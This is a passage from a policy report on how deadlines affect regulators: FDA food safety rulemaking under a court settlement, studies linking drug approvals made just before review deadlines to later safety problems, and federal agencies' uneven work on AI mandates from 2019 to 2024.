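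| Foreign suppliers | Jan. 4, 2012 | Oct. 31, 2015 | July 29, 2013 | Sept. 29, 2014 | Nov. 27, 2015 |
| Outside auditors | July 4, 2012 | Oct. 31, 2015 | July 29, 2013 | None | Nov. 27, 2015 |
| Sanitary transport | July 4, 2012 | March 31, 2016 | Feb. 5, 2014 | None | April 6, 2016 |
| Deliberate contamination | July 4, 2012 | May 31, 2016 | Dec. 24, 2013 | None | May 27, 2016 |

Six of the seven final rules came out three to four years after their statutory deadlines. All seven came out before their settlement deadlines or within four weeks after them, which is consistent with the FDA having submitted them on time. This fits a wider pattern of agencies meeting judicial deadlines far more often than statutory ones, but in this case the FDA had also negotiated the dates.

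### Second proposals and the farm water standards

The FDA had to revise and reissue parts of four of the seven proposals after reading the comments. For produce, it dropped a proposed nine-month wait between spreading raw manure and harvesting, pending more research. It decided that a farm would not become a "facility" just by packing another farm's produce. Brewers who already followed the human food rules would not have to meet a second full set of requirements to pass their used grain to farmers as animal feed. The FDA also added possible requirements for manufacturers to test products and check suppliers, which had not been in the text of its first proposed rule.

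These changes suggest the first proposals had flaws, even though all four were already late. They also show the value of consultation, since farmers and brewers knew things about their work that the FDA did not. Hamilton's original order would have prevented this second round because it required all comment periods to close by March 2014. The settlement removed that limit, as Food Quality & Safety's *The New Schedule for FSMA Rules* reports, and a produce industry association welcomed the extra time.

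The standards for farm water did not last, even after two rounds of comments. The 2015 produce rule set limits on *E. coli* bacteria in water that growers put on their crops. A farm using untreated water from a river or pond had to take at least 20 samples over two to four years and at least five a year after that. Growers found the scheme complicated and hard to apply to their different water sources. In 2019 the FDA postponed the water requirements for crops other than sprouts until 2022 for the largest farms, and until 2023 or 2024 for smaller ones. In May 2024 it replaced the sampling scheme for water used before harvest with yearly assessments of risks to each water source, such as nearby livestock. The new compliance dates ran from April 2025 for large farms to April 2027 for very small ones, more than 16 years after Congress passed the law.

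The FDA spent almost five years on the produce rule, so haste alone does not explain this failure. The agency based the *E. coli* limits on standards for swimming water, and a few more months of drafting would not have produced better evidence about irrigation.

The delay also left a known hazard in place. In spring 2018, before lettuce growers had to meet the water standards, an *E. coli* outbreak linked to romaine lettuce made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal near Yuma, Arizona. Nobody can be sure that the 2015 standards would have prevented the outbreak.

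The rule on deliberate contamination is another test case, because Hamilton refused to give the FDA more time to propose it. The agency had wanted to collect information and ideas from the public first. It published the proposal about three weeks after the court's deadline and later issued a final rule without a second proposal. There is no clear sign that the order damaged the rule, but one example is weak evidence, and an agency facing a court deadline may avoid a second proposal even when it would help.

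### Who can sue, and over which deadlines

To sue over a missed deadline, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the delay caused and that a court order could remedy. A company waiting for a decision on its product can usually show that it lost money, but someone who would merely be safer if the government acted has a harder time showing an injury. Sylvester, in *Compelling Compliance* (2024), gives the example of the REAL ID Act, a 2005 law on secure identity cards that the government was still not enforcing almost 20 years later. A citizen whose only complaint was being less secure would probably not have standing, because the Supreme Court does not accept grievances that everyone shares. A member of the public worried about an untested AI model could face the same obstacle.

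The food safety case also raised a difficulty with enforcing presidential deadlines. The groups sued the Office of Management and Budget as well, because the drafts had been under White House review far longer than the 90 days allowed by Executive Order 12866. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the food safety law gave that office no duty to act, and pointed to the order's standard statement that it creates no enforceable rights. The groups could not avoid the problem by calling the lateness "unreasonable delay", since section 706(1) applies only to action that the law requires. The government added that the order allowed extensions at an agency's request, with no stated limit, and that the FDA had asked for one. The two sides agreed to drop this claim in January 2013, so Hamilton never ruled on it.

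If a statute also requires the action, outsiders can still sue under the statute. The table compares presidential deadlines with the other kinds.

| Kind of deadline | Can outsiders sue over a miss? | What a court does |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory deadline | Yes, if they have standing | Orders action automatically or weighs the *TRAC* factors, depending on the circuit |
| Required action with no fixed date, or only a suggested one | Yes, if they have standing | Weighs the *TRAC* factors, including any suggested date |
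| Judicial deadline | Usually only the parties to the case | Enforces or changes the date, and in rare cases punishes the agency for contempt |
| Presidential deadline | Generally no | Nothing |
| Deadline in the agency's own regulations | Usually yes, if they have standing | In most courts, treats the date as binding |
| Statutory deadline with a hammer | Yes, but they seldom need to | Usually nothing, because the penalty takes effect automatically |

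Agencies can also get court deadlines changed. The *Consent Decree* (2019) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in a later case under the same food safety law, let the FDA extend a deadline if the plaintiffs agreed. If they did not, the agency had to ask the judge, normally at least 30 days before the deadline, and explain why it needed more time and how the delay would affect public health.

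### The argument over strict enforcement

Sylvester wants courts to order action whenever an agency misses a statutory deadline, because the deadline is part of the law and a judge who weighs it against other priorities is replacing Congress's decision with the court's own. The *TRAC* factors are also so flexible that agencies and plaintiffs cannot predict the result. Sylvester thinks both critics and supporters of powerful agencies should favor strict enforcement. Critics would see Congress keep more control over officials, and supporters would get the benefits of expert regulation, which begin only when the agency acts.

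Opponents reply, as the Administrative Conference did, that lawsuits let outsiders set an agency's priorities. Sylvester acknowledges the problem and describes a case in which plaintiffs asked a court in Washington to make the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issue nine overdue rules. Judges of the same court had ordered the EPA to produce more than 30 other rules the year before, and work on those had delayed the nine. Congress may also set a deadline that no agency could meet. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that an agency in that position should have an "impossibility defense", much as a party to a contract does.

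The food safety case supports part of this objection. The FDA had put the rule on deliberate contamination in its second group because it expected other rules to protect more people, and some of the same staff had to work on both groups. Hamilton's order made the agency move faster on a rule it considered less urgent. However, Congress had given both groups of rules the same urgency, and the FDA could have asked Congress for a later date.

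Plaintiffs have more influence when an agency has missed many deadlines and they choose which to take to court. The 2012 lawsuit did not cover another part of the same law, which required the FDA to list high-risk foods and propose record-keeping rules that would help investigators trace contaminated products. The list was due in January 2012 and the proposal a year later. The FDA had produced neither when the same two groups sued again in October 2018. The resulting consent decree set deadlines of September 2020 for the list and the proposal and November 2022 for a final rule. The FDA published the final rule in November 2022.

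A court order to publish a rule does not determine when companies must comply with it. The first lawsuit also sought an order from Hamilton making the FDA enforce parts of the 2011 law without waiting for the rules. The government answered that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, and her 2013 ruling dealt only with the overdue rules. The food-tracing rule required companies to comply by January 2026, and in 2025 the FDA proposed moving that date to July 2028.

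## Drug review at the FDA: deadlines paid for with staff

The food safety law required the FDA to write seven sets of rules, but the agency had too few specialists to write them. For new drugs, Congress tied the deadlines to money for staff. Drug review is also useful for studying mistakes made in haste, because the FDA later learns which approved drugs were unsafe.

### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about its rejecting them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees when they applied to sell new drugs. The FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and, in return, decide most applications by a set date. The program expires every five years unless Congress renews it.

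*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the FDA's time limits for reviewing drugs, known as review clocks, which start when a company submits its application. By 1997 the FDA was to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. Priority drugs are those that significantly improve on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative. A 1997 law cut the standard clock to ten months in stages. The FDA had to meet the new limit for 30 percent of standard applications by fiscal year 1999 and for 90 percent by 2002.

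Employment at the FDA's drug center rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth may have come before the fees introduced by the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, reports that the application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, and that the median drug approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the act. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

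Those totals are longer than the deadlines because each deadline covers only one round of review. The FDA can meet a deadline by declining to approve the drug for now, and the company can then try again. The painkiller Duract went through three rounds and took almost 28 months. The act added staff and set deadlines at the same time, so the fall in approval times doesn't show how much each contributed.

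No law requires the FDA to meet the dates, but if the agency did badly, Congress could let the fees lapse when the program came up for renewal, leaving many reviewers without salaries. This pressure is similar to the bonus for punctuality in Carpenter and Grimmer's model. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts critics' objection that the act would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs.

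Fees have not kept every drug review on time. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reports that the FDA began missing its deadlines more often around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, after meeting nearly all of them for over a decade. Fees also don't guarantee stable management. AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*, a review of Marty Makary's first year as FDA commissioner, counts five acting or permanent directors of the drug center under him.

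### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under consideration, adjusting for the drug center's staff size and for differences among the largest companies.

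After the six-month deadline for priority drugs took effect, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the chance of approval peaked in the 12th month under a 12-month deadline, then in the tenth month after Congress shortened the deadline to ten months.

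The shift to the tenth month is strong evidence that the deadlines caused approvals to bunch, since nothing else about the drugs would have made that month special from 1997 on. It is less clear that the chance of approval dropped after the deadline. For priority drugs it was still high in the seventh month, and for standard drugs with a ten-month deadline the drop was not statistically significant.

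The FDA promised to decide a share of applications on time but made no promise about the average review time. A decision one day late therefore counts the same as one a year late, which explains why reviewers would hurry before the deadline and relax after it.

### The 2008 study and its correction

In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the medical student Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label.

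Of the 313 drugs in the study, the FDA approved 97 in the last two months. About 14 of those (14 percent) had severe safety problems, compared with six or seven of the other 216 (3 percent). The main finding was therefore based on about 20 drugs with such problems.

The study also reported an odds ratio of 5.5 for safety withdrawals, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number still on sale, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The interval is wide because withdrawals are rare, so the data were compatible with either a fairly small difference between the groups or a very large one.

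A single drug can change the result of the FDA's own count substantially. The agency published a list of 314 drugs, of which only 11 had left the market for safety reasons by the end of 2007. The FDA had approved five of those 11 near their deadlines, including the painkiller Vioxx, and this gives an odds ratio of about 2.2. The ratio would be 3.2 if one more of the 11 had been a near-deadline approval, and 1.5 if one fewer had been. Lotronex, one of the other six, was a priority drug that the FDA approved after 7.4 months, not long after its six-month deadline.

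The FDA's economists and a colleague replied in the same journal that July, pointing out errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. He also put the raw data and a 151-page memo online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected result, which appears below with the original and the FDA's figures. The combined FDA row counts drugs on both of the agency's lists only once.

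| Source and outcome | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study: withdrawal or new boxed warning | 14% of 97 | 3% of 216 |
| Carpenter's correction: withdrawal or new boxed warning | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| FDA lists combined: withdrawal or new boxed warning | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) |
| FDA: withdrawal | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) |
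| FDA: new boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) |

Carpenter and the FDA reached the same rate for near-deadline drugs. They disagreed about the comparison group, where Carpenter's 5 percent is about 11 drugs and the FDA's lists contain 23. Part of the difficulty is deciding which warnings reflect on a drug's review, because a warning that covers a whole class is weak evidence of how carefully the FDA reviewed any one drug in it. Eight of the FDA's 19 boxed warnings in the comparison group went to psychiatric drugs in 2005 and 2006, when the agency was adding warnings to whole classes of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The same problem affects the near-deadline group, which includes two related diabetes drugs, Avandia and Actos, that received their warnings on the same day.

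The FDA found that neither difference in its own figures was statistically significant, but those figures do not show that deadlines are harmless. They are consistent with near-deadline drugs having anywhere from somewhat lower odds of withdrawal than other drugs to odds about seven times as high.

### Later tests

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues repeated the safety comparison with 337 drugs and more controls, including the disease the drug treated, how many drugs for it already existed, whether the drug had priority status, and how many drugs the company had brought to market before. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the estimates are still very imprecise. Near-deadline drugs also had about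 70 percent more safety alerts, but companies were not significantly more likely to discontinue some forms of them, such as a particular dose.

The study also looked at how haste could do harm. Reviewers usually settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of a review, including its warnings to doctors about who should not take the drug and what it should not be combined with. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time for labeling and for consulting outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to do so than other drugs, but that difference was significant in only one of two models.

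FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found a link that was neither robust nor statistically significant. An independent test would be useful, since they work for the agency whose decisions are in question.

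In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Healio (2017) reports that nearly a quarter were near-deadline approvals, and that 32 percent of all the drugs had a safety event over a median follow-up of almost 12 years. After adjusting for other differences, the study found that safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among the near-deadline drugs. Only three of the events were withdrawals. The rest were boxed warnings and safety communications, which are less serious on average but much more common, so including them gives a firmer estimate. The first event typically came more than four years after approval.

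### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined more than three decades of approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19 percent came in December, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before holidays. They increased in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

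None of these regulators had a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before a break. If so, abolishing the review deadlines would not eliminate bunching.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months, and drugs approved at the end of any month also had more. With full controls, the December result in the US data was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety, since a popular drug can collect more of them than a dangerous drug that few people take. Cohen and colleagues allowed for market size in the US data and still found the pattern.

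The calendar is a better test than the review clocks in one respect, because drugs do not become harder to assess in December. But officials still choose which applications to finish before the holidays. To check whether companies were timing their applications to get an easier review, Cohen and colleagues looked at US drugs whose decisions should have come due in December. Those drugs did not have more adverse effects, which suggests that companies were not doing this.

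The same result also raises a doubt about the main finding. If deciding in December made reviews worse, drugs due in December should have had somewhat more adverse effects as a group, unless the FDA often decided them in other months. But the extra adverse effects appeared only among drugs the FDA actually approved in December, so those drugs may have differed in some way that the data did not capture.

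### Harder cases or hasty reviews

A review may run up to its deadline because the drug is difficult to evaluate. An application with clean results might need only a few months, while one with worrying side effects could keep reviewers debating until the last week. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more safety problems even if reviewers had all the time they wanted.

Other research supports the first step of this argument, that slow cases are riskier. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues studied 560 drugs and found that those reviewed for more than 400 days tended to need safety action sooner, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Priority status could also complicate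 the comparison. FDA officials quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, note that priority drugs often treat serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more risk. However, the 2012 study allowed for priority status and still found a deadline effect.

The difficulty of reviewing a drug does not fully explain why drugs approved near the deadline had more problems. The hardest cases often run past the deadline and so fall in the comparison group. If difficulty were the whole explanation, they should raise that group's rate of problems and make near-deadline drugs look comparatively safe. The 2012 study also compares near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA approved at the same stage of review before it had deadlines. If the timing merely reflected difficulty, those earlier drugs should have had just as many problems, but the near-deadline drugs had more. That comparison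 has its own weakness, since drugs and safety monitoring changed between the two periods.

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, another study by FDA staff, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that priority status and an initial boxed warning predicted later safety problems, but that most other easily measured facts from the review did not. They concluded that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems. If so, extra time would not have prevented them. But reviewers also could not have spent longer on these drugs because they expected trouble, so the finding weakens the argument about harder cases as well. An experienced reviewer may still notice warning signs that are hard to record in a data set.

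The deadlines almost certainly changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. They probably also led to some unsafe approvals or poor labels. Downing and colleagues found a smaller effect than the first study had, and their estimate is probably more accurate because they had more events to count.

### Errors against earlier access

Cohen and colleagues estimated how many deaths might result from rushed approvals in December. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 reports of adverse effects each. An extra 20 percent comes to about 18,500 reports a year. In the US data, 7.6 percent of reports involved a death, so the result is

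77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

Other assumptions gave totals of up to 9,000. These figures are based on the assumptions that the drug caused the death in every such report, although a report records only a suspicion, and that rushing explains the whole 20 percent. However, many adverse effects go unreported.

The lower estimate works out at about 18 deaths per December drug. If a proper review would have taken one more month, the drug would have to save more than 18 lives in that month for the rush to be worthwhile. A new treatment for a common and fatal disease might do so, but a slightly better allergy pill would not. Cohen and colleagues had no data on the benefits, so they did not say whether the rush was harmful overall. They argued that regulators who are too cautious should relax their standards all year rather than just before Christmas. They suggested capping each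 month's approvals at twice the recent average, or giving drugs from the busiest periods a second look before they go on sale.

The case for the user-fee act is stronger, because it came with a fall in approval times of about a year. Patients who would have died waiting gained a great deal, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Their studies compare drugs within the same system and do not measure whether drugs became less safe overall. But the deadlines can't be credited with the whole year, since more reviewers would have shortened the wait even without them, while the errors that come from bunching are due to the deadlines alone. None of these studies separates the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the added staff.

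A different goal, such as a shorter average review time, might keep much of the speed with less rushing. The FDA could take an extra month on a difficult application without counting it as a failure, and make up the time on easier ones. But companies would be less able to predict when they would get a decision.

### Reviewing a product and writing guidance

A drug reviewer starts with a finished application. The company has already run the trials, which usually take five to ten years, and may submit 100,000 pages. Someone writing guidance has to choose the questions and collect the evidence after the deadline is set. The 30-day window for government access to AI models in a recent presidential order is closer to drug review, although testers may still have to design the tests.

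Drug reviewers can also meet the deadline by rejecting an application. A rejection stops the review clock and gives the company more work to do, and the product stays off the market in the meantime. Officials who run out of time to write guidance have no such option, so they can only miss the date or publish something less thorough than they intended.

A bad drug approval can injure people before anyone notices. Poor guidance is easier to correct, but the agency may never learn that it was poor, because nobody collects reports of the problems it causes.

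The FDA also receives between 100 and 150 new drug applications a year, so it can predict its workload, hire reviewers and learn from experience. The fees pay for those reviewers every year. An agency ordered to write one guidance document in 60 days seldom gets money for it, and even if it did, it could hardly recruit and train anyone before the document was due.

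## Federal AI mandates in the United States, 2019 to January 2025

US presidents and Congress have governed AI mostly by giving agencies one-off assignments, often with short deadlines and little new money. Two executive orders and a law from 2019 and 2020 contained 45 such requirements, and an October 2023 executive order added 150 more. Agencies carried out the 2023 requirements far more reliably than the earlier ones, although outside researchers could confirm only part of what the White House reported as finished.

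### The early mandates

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019, directing agencies to prioritize AI research and plan how they would regulate AI. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI and directed agencies to publish lists of their AI systems. The AI in Government Act became law later that month. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until September 2021 to issue guidance on buying and using AI. It also required the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, to create or update a job category for AI work.

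Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether agencies had done what these three documents required. They searched the texts for instructions such as "shall publish" and sorted the 45 they found into tasks with a deadline, tasks without one, and continuing duties with no specific end product. In October and November 2022 they searched public documents for evidence on each requirement, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt when an instruction was ambiguous.

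| Source of the requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unconfirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

These counts come from the paper's percentages, with two column headings switched because they contradict its text. The text gives the number of requirements agencies had implemented as 11, but only 12 fits its figure of 27 percent. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) had published the first version of the audit, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, in December 2022. That version put the share more loosely at "less than 40%".

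More than half of the requirements were unconfirmed, so the audit's results depended on what the public could see as well as on what agencies had done. Agencies could follow many instructions, such as taking part in interagency groups, without producing a public document. Other instructions led to documents that the public never saw. The AI in Government Act required the personnel office to send Congress a plan for the new job category by May 2021, and Lawrence and colleagues counted this as not done. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could ask for internal documents. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) reports that the office sent the plan in December 2021, about seven months late.

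Under the two executive orders, agencies had verifiably completed more of the tasks with deadlines than of those without. The method may explain part of the difference, because a task with a deadline usually produces a document that researchers can look for. The pattern was the opposite under the AI in Government Act, where Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies had met none of the four requirements with deadlines. Those deadlines were statutory, but they would have been hard to enforce in court, because probably no one could have shown that a missing memo on buying AI had injured them.

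Much of the completed work was late. Executive Order 13859 told OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI, and Lawrence and colleagues found that the memo came out about 16 months after its deadline. Consultation explains little of the delay, because OMB took comments for two months in early 2020 on a draft it had published after the deadline. Under the same order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, published a plan for AI standards on time in August 2019, after a public request for information and a workshop with more than 400 people. NIST was doing familiar work, while OMB had to settle a new policy for the whole government.

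### Missing plans and inventories

OMB's memo told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan by May 2021. Each plan had to identify the laws that let the agency regulate AI, the information it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering. An agency that has not worked this out is poorly placed to regulate AI. Lawrence and colleagues looked at 41 agencies in late 2022 and found plans from only five. The Department of Energy had filled in every section of its plan with "None", while the Department of Health and Human Services had identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

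The 88 percent figure may exaggerate the failure, because it was unclear which agencies had to write a plan. The order left that decision to a White House committee. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee which agencies it had chosen, got no answer, and drew up their own list. GAO later learned that the White House science office had designated 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies but had not told them. Two agencies said they did not know whether they had been designated.

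GAO found six designated agencies that acknowledged having authority to regulate AI. By September 2023, more than two years after the deadline, only two of the six had written a plan. The Department of the Interior blamed a lack of resources, Homeland Security had set up a working group, and Transportation's plan was still in interagency review.

Agencies also had to publish inventories of their AI systems by March 2022. Of the 220 agencies that the 2020 order might have covered, 168 (76 percent) had not published one by that November. Some may have had no AI to report, and the instructions did not say whether agencies without AI still had to respond. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked separately at 49 agencies that an earlier study had found were using AI. Of these, 23 (47 percent) had not published an inventory.

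The published inventories had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the facial recognition system it uses to check travelers, but its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, left the system out of its inventory. The order's broad definition of AI made omissions more likely, since agencies had to decide for themselves which software counted.

More agencies had complied by the time of GAO's audit, but many of their inventories were flawed. Twenty of the 23 large civilian agencies had an inventory, and together they listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information on every use, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

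### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It covered safety, civil rights, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, and began a drive to hire AI specialists. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies responsible for them. About 72 percent of the requirements had deadlines. Of those deadlines, 94 percent fell within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days. Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines were short because much of the work may already have been under way and because a new president could revoke the order after the next election.

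After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due by then. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) compared that claim with official documents, agency announcements and press reports. It confirmed that agencies had fully implemented 11 of the 21. It classed another eight as in progress, a category that covered partly completed work, work whose extent was unclear, and continuing duties. For the last two, it found no conclusive evidence beyond the White House's statement.

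The success rate is 90 percent if work in progress counts and 52 percent if it doesn't. Stanford HAI emphasized the higher figure at the time and the lower one in a later summary, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The lower figure better tests the claim that the work was complete. By day 180, 69 requirements had come due, including the original 21. The White House again reported that all were complete, but Stanford HAI could confirm 49 (71 percent).

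Some of the gaps had good reasons. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure. Even a list of the agencies that had not finished could have shown an attacker where defenses were weak. The order also required AI companies to report on their most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defense. The Commerce Department likewise did not disclose what the companies told it. Outsiders could tell that the reporting had begun, but not whether officials had the expertise to interpret the reports.

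Public information was also missing on matters unrelated to security. The White House said the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, but Stanford HAI found no announcement or other details. The main evidence that the health department had created a required task force was a senior official's testimony to Congress, and the public could learn little about what the task force did.

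Much of the visible work in the first 90 days was preparation. Agencies created two task forces and published seven requests for information or comments. These were reasonable first steps that an agency can take in 90 days without much technical expertise. The National Science Foundation's work was more substantial. It launched a pilot program with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners to give researchers computing power and data.

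Auditors with access to internal records reached a more favorable conclusion. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them by that summer. GAO had chosen requirements with clear deliverables, which are probably easier to complete, and two of the 13 only required officials to consider taking an action. GAO also counted late work as complete, including a framework for approving AI cloud services that was due in January and came out on June 27.

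### The budget office's memo on agency use of AI

The order gave OMB 150 days to tell agencies how to use AI responsibly. OMB issued the memo, M-24-10, on the day of the deadline, March 28, 2024. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and the largest agencies to set up governance boards. For AI that could affect people's safety or rights, agencies also had to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing a system in realistic conditions before using it and monitoring it afterward. GAO found that the memo contained all nine elements the order required.

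But OMB had more than 150 days to prepare. It published a draft on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so it must have written most of the text beforehand. The AI in Government Act had also required it to issue guidance on much the same subject by September 2021. OMB missed that deadline by two and a half years but met Biden's to the day, even though outsiders can generally enforce only statutory deadlines.

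The public had about five weeks, until December 5, to comment on the draft. That is near the short end of the usual 30 to 60 days for a proposed rule, though OMB did not have to take comments on guidance. The final memo gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply the safeguards, four months longer than the draft had allowed. OMB may have decided its first timetable was too tight.

The memo's main weakness was its exceptions. It did not cover national security systems, and a chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding that the safeguard would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Many of these officers also ran their agency's technology or data operations, so they could end up deciding on waivers for their own projects.

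### NIST's profile for generative AI

The order gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to extend its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The framework is a voluntary guide from January 2023 that helps organizations identify and reduce the risks of AI. NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which extends the framework, on the day it was due. It had released a draft on April 29 and again taken comments for about five weeks, until June 2.

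NIST had also started early, forming a public working group on generative AI in mid-2023, months before the order. The group grew to more than 2,500 members. As with the OMB memo, the deadline mainly set the date for finishing work already under way, so neither document is evidence that an agency could produce guidance of the same quality from scratch in five or nine months.

The profile describes 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. The risks include false statements that a model presents as fact and help with making chemical or biological weapons. NIST cut the number of actions from more than 400 in the draft to just over 200 in the final version, which made the profile easier to use, though 200 is still a lot for a small company. The actions are also general, advising developers to test for a danger without specifying what result is safe enough. An official deciding whether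 a company should release a frontier model would need much more specific tests. Those tests became the job of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST.

### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

OMB's memo also gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days, until September 2024, to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that they did not use AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined public records up to October 20, 2024.

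Among 35 large agencies, 22 had published a plan or statement by the deadline, and eight more did so within weeks. That brought the total to 86 percent, compared with 12 percent for the plans required under the 2019 order. The two figures are not fully comparable because the researchers had to guess which agencies the 2019 requirement covered. But that uncertainty cannot explain such a large gap, and even in a narrower count, GAO found plans from only two of six agencies.

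Of the 42 agencies that filed full versions of the new plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 25 said they had developed guidance on generative AI. Only 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. The deadline had led more agencies to set up committees than working safeguards, although some may have had safeguards they did not describe.

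Of the 266 agencies in the study, 80 had publicly named a chief AI officer. About 89 percent of these officers already had another senior job, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had hired someone from outside government. Sixty days is hardly enough time for an outside search. FedScoop's *Stanford report* describes interviews in which officials defended the double roles as practical, given tight deadlines and limited budgets. Officials at large agencies acknowledged that a full-time officer would have advantages, since questions from Congress and the press could take up much of a part-time officer's attention.

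One interviewee thought that even the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. Just over half the officers had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those appeared to have worked mainly on AI. The researchers warned that fast reporting deadlines could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper without providing real leadership.

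Agencies also asked for little money. About 65 percent made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets, though budget uncertainty may have discouraged some. Agencies that did make a request sought an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer's office, which might pay for one or two specialists. The Department of Defense, which requested $435 million, was a large exception.

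### Why agencies did better under the 2023 order

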